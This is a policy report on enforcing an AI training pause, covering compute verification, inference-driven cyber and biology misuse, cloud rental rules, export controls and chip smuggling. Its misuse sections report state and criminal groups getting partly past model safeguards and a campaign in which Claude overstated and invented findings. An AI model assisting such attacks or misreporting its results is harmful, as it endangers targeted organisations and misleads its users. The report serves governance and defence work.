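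The coalition would first have to find the chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, data on power use, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites. This step matters as much as anything done inside the data centres, because even perfect inspections of declared sites would not detect training at an undeclared one.

Under the treaty, a cluster must be registered if it exceeds either of two limits. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. The original limit was 15,840 trillion operations a second, the combined speed of 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on the same 16 chips. MIRI estimates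 that this addition nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware.

The change most affects chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. It took 17 H200s to exceed the old limit, but it takes only ten to exceed the new one. For the slower H20, the number falls from 108 to 14. Training takes 16 bytes per weight, so the new limit of 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights. The same memory can run a considerably larger model, so the limit restricts training more than inference.

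The memory limit makes no difference to a site like Colossus 1, which exceeds the computing limit almost 14,000 times over. It matters for small clusters and brings more ordinary users into the system. A university department with ten H200s would have to register with an international body, even if it never trained anything larger than a specialised research model.

### Domestic rules and rival states

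Most of the elaborate equipment is intended for governments that don't trust each other. A government enforcing a rule on its own companies can make do with less, because it can demand documents, question staff and punish lies.

Auditors could start with the company's job schedules and customer bills. If the bills account for only half the tokens the fleet could have produced, the company has to explain what it did with the rest of its capacity. Some explanations would be innocent, such as low demand at night or long prompts that take time to process. The bills also help show whether the company ran the inference for outside customers or for its own researchers.

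At a leased site, the owner could help with the check. SpaceX could in principle meter the traffic or power at Colossus 1 without reading Anthropic's data, but the contract would have to allow this, and SpaceX would have to convince auditors that the readings were genuine. In the weakest version of the protocol that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, the operator vouches for its own readings, which is more credible in a country where a false statement can lead to prosecution. A stronger version has security hardware certify the readings.

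Penalties make up for some gaps in detection. Cankaya's system overview uses a standard condition from computer security, under which cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a company expected to gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run and had a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty above $5 billion would deter it. This assumes the company believes both the chance of being caught and the penalty are real. The government could also raise the chance of detection cheaply by rewarding employees who report violations.

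Between rival states, no court can impose the $5 billion, and the gain may be a military advantage that a government values far more. The government may also be breaking the rules itself, and it could pressure employees to stay silent, which makes whistleblowers and interviews less dependable. Harack and colleagues regard personnel-based checks as quick to set up and useful alongside other methods, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

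Cankaya's system overview assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cooperate to deceive the inspectors, and the inspecting government tries to use its access to steal secrets. Neither side can trust a complicated chip supplied by the other. Three decades of nuclear arms-control research produced no electronics that both sides could trust except extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore has each side run the same check on its own equipment and release a result only if the answers agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* applies the same principle to a network tap, though the design is so far only schematic.

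A domestic pause could begin with fairly simple checks, and the equipment built for it could later support an agreement with another country. The simple checks themselves are less likely to be enough for such an agreement. Records that satisfy a US regulator would not reassure China, which cannot punish an American company for falsifying them.

### What inspection costs in privacy and secrecy

Monitoring becomes more intrusive as the questions it has to answer become more specific. A power meter or a bandwidth limit reveals how busy a data centre is, but not what its customers wrote. Even that may interest its competitors. Checking outputs by re-running them requires access to customers' requests and the model's weights. The most intrusive proposal in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would have software examine all inference, including users' prompts, the model's use of tools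 and its answers, for signs of forbidden research. Hospitals, law firms and government departments would have good reason to object to this.

Inspections can protect customers' privacy by keeping the content away from human inspectors. Anthropic's Clio system already analyses how people use Claude and gives staff only general summaries. In another design, an AI auditor reads private files but may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". These methods expose less customer data, but customers still have to trust the software and the people who decide what it looks for.

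Keeping weights secret is a harder problem between states, because a leak could give a rival the model whose spread the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal. The sealed rooms in Cankaya's design keep the weights on the operator's premises, but every monitored site would need one, and each room is another place where a leak could occur. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. There would be fewer rooms to protect, but sensitive data would have to travel to the centre in encrypted form.

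Cryptography may eventually make both arrangements unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the weights or the customer's request. These proofs are currently slow to produce. One method takes about 800 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. But inspectors need only a sample, and 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of a fleet's inference broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result.

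Good security against theft would make inspection less risky. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities designed to protect models from the most capable foreign governments, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology. But any device that inspectors install has to meet the same standard, or attackers could use it to break in.

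Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power, especially if the equipment can shut down chips as well as monitor them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting checks to very large clusters, which would exempt most businesses and individuals.

A government that only wants to know whether a cluster is training models can avoid much of the intrusion on customers' privacy, because traffic, power and billing records reveal a good deal without anyone reading prompts. Finding out whether customers are misusing the models requires someone to examine their requests, which the company serving them is usually best placed to do.

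## Misuse through the models that the added capacity serves

A data centre that provably only serves customers can still add to misuse, because some of its extra computation reaches the few users who intend harm. How much it helps them depends on what a model can do with more running time and whether they were short of running time before.

### More capability from the same weights

A model with fixed weights can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. It can also work for hours as an agent, running code, reading the result and deciding what to do next. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run, so rules that apply only to training are no longer enough.

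An inference floor restricts the inference a company can use for its own training, but encourages what Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls inference at deployment. The capability available to customers can therefore keep rising even if nobody trains a new model.

Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute. MIRI gives a similar figure, with about 25 times as much inference making up for a tenfold cut in training compute. At MIRI's rate, a user who runs ten times as much inference on a task gets the benefit of about five times as much training compute, which is roughly a year's growth in the compute used for frontier training runs. A one-year pause in training could therefore lose much of its effect on tasks for which users can afford ten times as much inference.

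Extra inference compute can only partly replace training compute. Performance usually levels off once the inference budget has grown by a few factors of ten, and MIRI found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. Larger models also gain more from extra inference on long, difficult tasks. So stopping the next training run still prevents some capabilities that customers couldn't get by running the current model for longer.

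The benefit also varies by subject. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested models with different token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

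AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a computer system can often see at once whether a step succeeded, but someone growing cells in a laboratory may wait days to find out, and the model can't check the result for them. More serving capacity will therefore probably help hackers more than people trying to make biological weapons.

Ord is less reassuring about chemical and biological weapons. A person seeking information about them needs good performance on only a few tasks, and can use a great deal of inference on each. More models could then reach a dangerous level, including some trained with too little compute to exceed a regulatory threshold. But if every task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This would limit misuse that depends on volume, and adding chips would relax the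 limit.

### Whether attackers run short of compute

The best public measurements of what a long attack requires come from The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by AISI. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress at that limit. No model has completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens allowed.

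A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A pause that let developers keep refining their existing models could therefore allow sizeable gains.

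These networks were easier targets than most real ones. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The computation was cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at shorter tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt would cost $120, and a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost $400 per success. Mythos Preview may well cost several times more per token. Even so, the price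 would be small for a criminal group like one that Anthropic tracked in 2026, which wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data it had stolen from one victim.

Such attacks also use very little of a large data centre's capacity. If a chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens takes about 28 hours on one chip. A cluster with Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs could run about 190,000 such attempts a day. An attacker with one target, or even a few dozen, already had enough computing power before anyone moved a training cluster to commercial work.

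Someone carrying out long attacks on many organisations could run short of compute. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. An hour of human work takes millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. Spending a billion tokens on each of 10,000 organisations would take 10 trillion tokens, which is more than half a day of the whole cluster's output. At AISI's average price, this would cost around $2 million. Cheaper and more plentiful inference would help this kind of attacker.

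Attackers do go to some trouble to obtain inference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the use to a customer's account. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

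Attackers may steal API keys even when they can afford inference, because stolen keys can be resold and make the activity appear to come from the legitimate customer. But if a provider with spare capacity raises its customers' usage limits, each stolen key becomes more useful to a thief.

### Documented misuse

The first well-documented case of AI carrying out most of a hacking campaign dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

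Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests a second, far faster than human operators could work. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.

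GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so Claude mainly saved the group skilled labour. More inference could supply more of that labour. But Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service and had no way to measure what the group would have achieved without Claude. A well-resourced state group could presumably have attacked many of the same targets with more people.

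*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Most users (69%) wanted help building tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used the model to move through a network they had already entered, and these users tended to have the highest risk scores.

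Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts they had plenty of detail about, and Claude itself graded part of the score. The figures suggest the banned users were trying more dangerous things, but don't measure how many attacks succeeded or how much misuse went unnoticed.

By late summer 2026, Anthropic was seeing similar methods among lone criminals and activists as well as state groups. One Chinese-speaking group ran agents around the clock to search security products for flaws. In a month, a single automated process reported more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Running time may well matter for this kind of misuse, because each additional hour of searching can turn up something new.

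### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial with a quite different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. The other group could use only the internet.

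Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with the models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference could have been due to chance. It also got further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

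Participants who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues could test this. If that holds more widely, giving novices more inference would not help them much. Getting accurate answers and recognising wrong ones seemed to be a bigger problem for them than a lack of inference. For example, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, which beginners have trouble spotting.

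The trial can't rule out a significant effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. They used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. A trained biologist might get much more from a model than a beginner, because he would know what to ask and could check the answers.

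### Controls between the user and the model

A company that hosts a model can control who uses it and how. It can check who opens an account and where they are. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers to block dangerous ones. It can also use software and investigators to monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal, and set rate limits on how much one account can use in a given period.

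Repurposing compute most directly affects rate limits. After Anthropic used the Colossus 1 lease to double Claude Code's limits, a hostile user could do up to twice as much before the company noticed and closed the account.

A company can also offer the same model in more and less restricted forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under different safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions. Guru and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Anthropic, whose Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals do work that could serve either attack or defence. Such arrangements let a company give defenders extra capacity without giving every customer the same abilities, but they depend heavily on the vetting, since a stolen account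 or a dishonest member could expose the less restricted version.

No company appears to publish the share of harmful requests that get through these controls, so outsiders can't tell how often they fail. In the cases Anthropic reports, the safeguards partly worked. In one Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent in other parts of the work. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success.

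Closing an account doesn't undo work already done. The Yemeni group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. A consultant apparently working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with other models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant had no effect on it.

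The controls on Anthropic's strongest models may be working better. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. However, Anthropic only announced Mythos Preview in April, so people had less time to try to misuse it, and the company can't count misuse it didn't detect. There is even less evidence on biology. WDBO, a US radio station, reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models, but that doesn't show how well the new safeguards work.

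Some of the repurposed compute could run better controls. A company with idle training chips could easily supply the extra 20% of compute that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses, but investigators are harder to add. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign after detecting it, banning accounts as it found them. A company that doubled its customers without hiring more investigators would probably take longer to investigate some cases.

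### The case for more hosted capacity

The main argument for serving more customers is that the company keeps control of a model it hosts, which it can't do once people download the weights. It can block a new kind of attack the day it discovers it. It can also close the attackers' accounts and warn their victims, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. A larger and cheaper hosted service could draw some users away from open-weight models, so more activity would be monitored.

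This argument works better for careless or opportunistic misusers than for determined ones. Someone who expects a ban can turn to an open-weight model. AISI estimates that these models lagged frontier models on cyber tasks by six to ten months for most of 2025, and that the gap has since shrunk. Open-weight models therefore limit how much hosted controls can achieve. They also limit how much harm extra hosted capacity can add, because a larger commercial service makes less difference to an attacker who can get nearly the same help elsewhere.

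Defenders can use the same capacity to find flaws. In July 2026, AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for weaknesses. One model found a serious weakness using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. The weakness would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is a single case, and the defenders were AI experts with full access to their own system.

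If attackers keep finding flaws for as long as they keep spending, defenders may have to outspend them. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from the Mythos Preview results that securing a system means spending more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will spend to exploit them. On this view, a shortage of inference would hurt defenders, and moving training chips to commercial work could make everyone safer.

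Defenders have an advantage with widely shared software, because finding and repairing one flaw can protect everyone who uses it. They can also search for flaws before releasing the software, while attackers have to wait. But an attacker may need only one flaw and can choose where to look. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, which takes people and time, so a hospital with old systems and a small technical staff gains little from a longer list of them.

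### When extra capacity matters

Extra serving capacity adds little to misuse when something other than computation limits the misuser. This seems to be the case for novices in biology, at least with the models of 2025. It is also the case for a targeted attack on one organisation, which already costs little compared with what a successful attacker can gain.

Capacity matters more when each additional attempt has a fair chance of producing something useful, as in automated fraud, searching for new software flaws or attacking thousands of organisations at once. The danger also increases if a company uses its new capacity to release a powerful model it had held back for lack of chips, or to let agents run for much longer, because users would then gain new abilities as well as more volume.

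In the worst case, attempted misuse grows in proportion to capacity. If controls stop 99% of attempts and a company increases its capacity tenfold, the controls would have to stop 99.9% to keep the harm at its old level. Capacity probably doesn't limit most attackers that tightly, so misuse should grow more slowly. A company can reduce it further by expanding its monitoring along with the service, keeping strict limits on new accounts, and giving vetted defenders access to the strongest cyber functions first.

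## Renting, reselling and diverting the machines

A company that serves its own model on its own chips can see what customers ask for and can cut them off. It loses some of that control when it rents the chips out, and nearly all of it when it sells them. Most of the rules that then apply come from US export law, which is meant to keep advanced chips from China and a few other countries and mostly doesn't address criminals or terrorists elsewhere.

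### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out compute should be responsible for checking their customers. Banks already have to identify their customers, keep records and act against illegal payments, and airlines have similar duties towards passengers. The paper proposes that compute providers protect models from theft, record who used how much compute, verify what large customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. AI companies with their own data centres would have the same duties, so they couldn't escape the checks by calling their use internal.

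A provider already knows how many chips each customer used and for how long, because it needs both to write a bill. From these it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, and about 9 × 10^23 at 35% utilisation. That is too little for a training run the size of GPT-4's, so the provider can rule one out from the bill alone.

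Providers can also infer something about a job from the size and timing of the order. A large training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, while a public AI service is busiest when its users are awake. Traffic between machines also helps to distinguish the two. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute the training used. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on, or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

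A customer who spreads a job over several providers is harder to assess, because each provider sees only part of it. A bigger problem for preventing misuse is that Heim and colleagues designed these checks for customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would cost less than $150, at $2 to $3 an hour for an H100. A provider couldn't tell from the bill or the traffic whether such a job removes a model's safeguards or is a legitimate one of the same size.

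For small jobs, checking the customer's identity matters more than classifying the job. Identity checks may deter some people and will help investigators afterwards, but they do little against someone using a stolen account, because the provider has checked the account's real owner.

### Where the law on customer checks stands

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers identified their own customers. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked a year later, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to cover domestic customers who train at frontier scale as well, but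 the US doesn't seem to have adopted that either.

In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The bill only permits these reports, which suggests that providers had no general duty to make them.

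The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore often rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

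BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires anyone supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre to have a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

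The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's own measure of chip performance, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 35% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 45 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, two and a half years to repeat GPT-4's training run and 61 years to repeat Grok 4's. The rule could therefore make it much harder for a Chinese company to rent a frontier cluster, but the company could still rent more than enough compute below the threshold to modify an existing model.

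The rule also applies to chips already in place. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorisation. A company that handed a large training cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese tenant would need a licence even if no chip moved. The same applies to data centres that US companies run abroad. Operators already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

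WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed a new law. A court may have to decide.

Even if the rule survives, it covers only some of the machines and people that matter for misuse. BIS describes it as restricting overseas data centres, so a cluster in Memphis such as Colossus 1 seems to fall outside it, though other export and sanctions rules may apply to particular customers. Whether the rule applies depends mainly on where the customer's company has its headquarters, so it does not cover a European criminal who rents eight H100s.

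BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a narrower rule from January, sets more detailed conditions on who uses the chips. It allows case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The recipient must check its own customers and limit what they can do remotely, including training and inference. The exporter must list remote users from eight jurisdictions, including Russia and Iran. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites these conditions as an example of existing strict chip regulation, but they apply only to licences for these exports. They may now affect few machines, because Nvidia has said it stopped selling H200s under such licences.

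Other governments seem to have done less about rented compute. The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop, distribute or use AI systems, but doesn't generally require anyone to check who is renting chips. The UK appears to have no such rule. China requires real names for many online services, which helps identify cloud account holders but doesn't show what they are training. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Heim and colleagues warned that if only some countries required checks, customers could move their work to the others.

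### Tenants and subtenants

Renting is harder to supervise when several companies stand between the chipmaker and the user. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes one such chain, citing the Wall Street Journal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 racks of GB200s and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

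A GB200's GPU is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so this cluster was equivalent to nearly 6,000 H100s. It could repeat GPT-4's training run in about four months at 35% utilisation. It is more than seven times the November rule's licensing threshold. Telepolis.pl mentions similar allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their models on rented chips in South-East Asia.

In a chain like this, the chipmaker knows who bought the servers and the operator knows its own tenant. If the tenant sublets, the operator may not know who the subtenant is, or may know only a company name. The operator can still switch off the machines, but that could also cut off innocent customers who share them. The tenant can close just the subtenant's account, but only the subtenant knows exactly what the job is for.

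The November rule is meant to give suppliers more information about who uses the data centres they supply. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and must treat it as a warning sign if the data centre refuses to answer or can't. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that access through an intermediary counts, and that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks.

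The rule also covers permitted customers who use the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. An operator in Thailand might therefore need to identify its tenant's clients as well as the tenant. That will be difficult, particularly when the tenant has thousands of clients.

A private contract can impose some of the same controls where the law does not. The owner can forbid subletting without consent, require the names of large subtenants, and keep the right to suspend service. These terms are easy to write, but enforcing them requires someone to read the reports and be willing to lose a paying customer.

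### Selling used chips

An owner who sells a chip can no longer inspect bills for its use, measure its network traffic or switch it off. A sales contract can forbid certain uses, but the seller has no practical way to detect a breach and may have no claim against anyone who buys the chip from the first buyer.

Used chips can stay in service for years. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, though an AI chip may stop being worth its electricity sooner. Meta recorded about 220 failures of GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and about 62% would still work after five years if none could be repaired. The true figure is probably higher.

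Nobody seems to publish a reliable price series for used data-centre GPUs or data on who buys them. The likeliest buyers are smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses that want their own machines. The price of new chips sets a rough ceiling on used prices, since few people would pay more for an old chip than for a new one that does the same work. Astral Codex Ten says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $170,000 in 2028 and $84,000 in 2030. A shortage of new chips would keep used prices higher, while the greater electricity use of old chips would push them lower.

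At roughly these prices, a small organisation could also buy a private cluster just small enough that Scher and colleagues would leave it unmonitored. A developer that sold off a large training fleet would add to the supply and might make such clusters affordable sooner, but the general fall in prices would have much the same effect within a few years.

US law still applies to some chips after they are sold abroad. The supplier must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs a licence. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports the shipments. BIS has confirmed in guidance that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever the subsidiary is (described in *BIS confirms advanced chip license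 requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Inside the United States, an ordinary resale is not an export, and there appears to be no national register of who owns AI chips.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, every buyer would have to register with the government, accept inspections and get permission to resell. The Institute for Progress separately recommends that BIS track where US chips are sold. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and keep records. The comparison works fairly well for new chips, which come from a handful of factories. It works less well for chips already sold, because a regulator would first have to find them and because GPUs, unlike pills, can be reused.

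### Diversion and location checks

Estimates of how many controlled chips reach China illegally are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. However, smugglers sell to many buyers, so the total does not indicate the size of any one cluster.

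*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At the 2025 price, $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100-equivalents, and eight such deals would buy about 26,000. Buyers probably get fewer chips per dollar than this, since smugglers charge for the risk. The office also said some chips had reached military research institutions.

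Prosecutors have brought cases on a similar scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme whose participants exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecution can punish the sellers, but buyers usually keep the chips they have already received.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House had not yet voted on the bill. A reward could help a good deal because moving several thousand chips requires brokers, freight companies and technicians, any of whom might report it.

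The Chip Security Act would go further and require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips.

The third method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

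maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, provided the chip can prove its identity securely. Using several servers in different places could narrow down which country the chip is in. If a chip stops responding, the authorities have a reason to investigate, but they don't learn where it went.

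People in the industry publicly disagree about whether this would work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment on Foster's account. In 2025 it developed optional software that lets data-centre owners see where their chips are, so the basic technique seems feasible, but making it hard for an uncooperative owner to defeat is more difficult.

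Congress seems close to requiring it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions to that act on Chinese access through overseas data centres. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

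Location checks would help against smuggling, and a developer that sold its old chips could use them to find out if the chips left the country. The checks would not show what the chips were running. The buyer could keep them in the right building and still train a forbidden model or serve an undisclosed tenant.

### Whether scattered chips add up to a cluster

If hundreds of owners end up with the chips from a training fleet, they could in principle connect them over the internet and train a model together. The obstacle is the slow connection, although distributed training methods reduce how much data has to cross it.

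Astral Codex Ten wrote in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The published runs are consistent with this. In 2024 Prime Intellect coordinated machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2026 contributors released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that they had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the estimate for Grok 4.

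The computing for INTELLECT-1 would cost about $100,000 to $150,000 on H100s rented at $2 to $3 an hour and run at 35% utilisation. On the same assumptions, the computing for Covenant-72B would cost about $750,000 to $1.2 million. The organisers' real costs will have differed, because utilisation varied and they also paid for failed experiments, staff and software.

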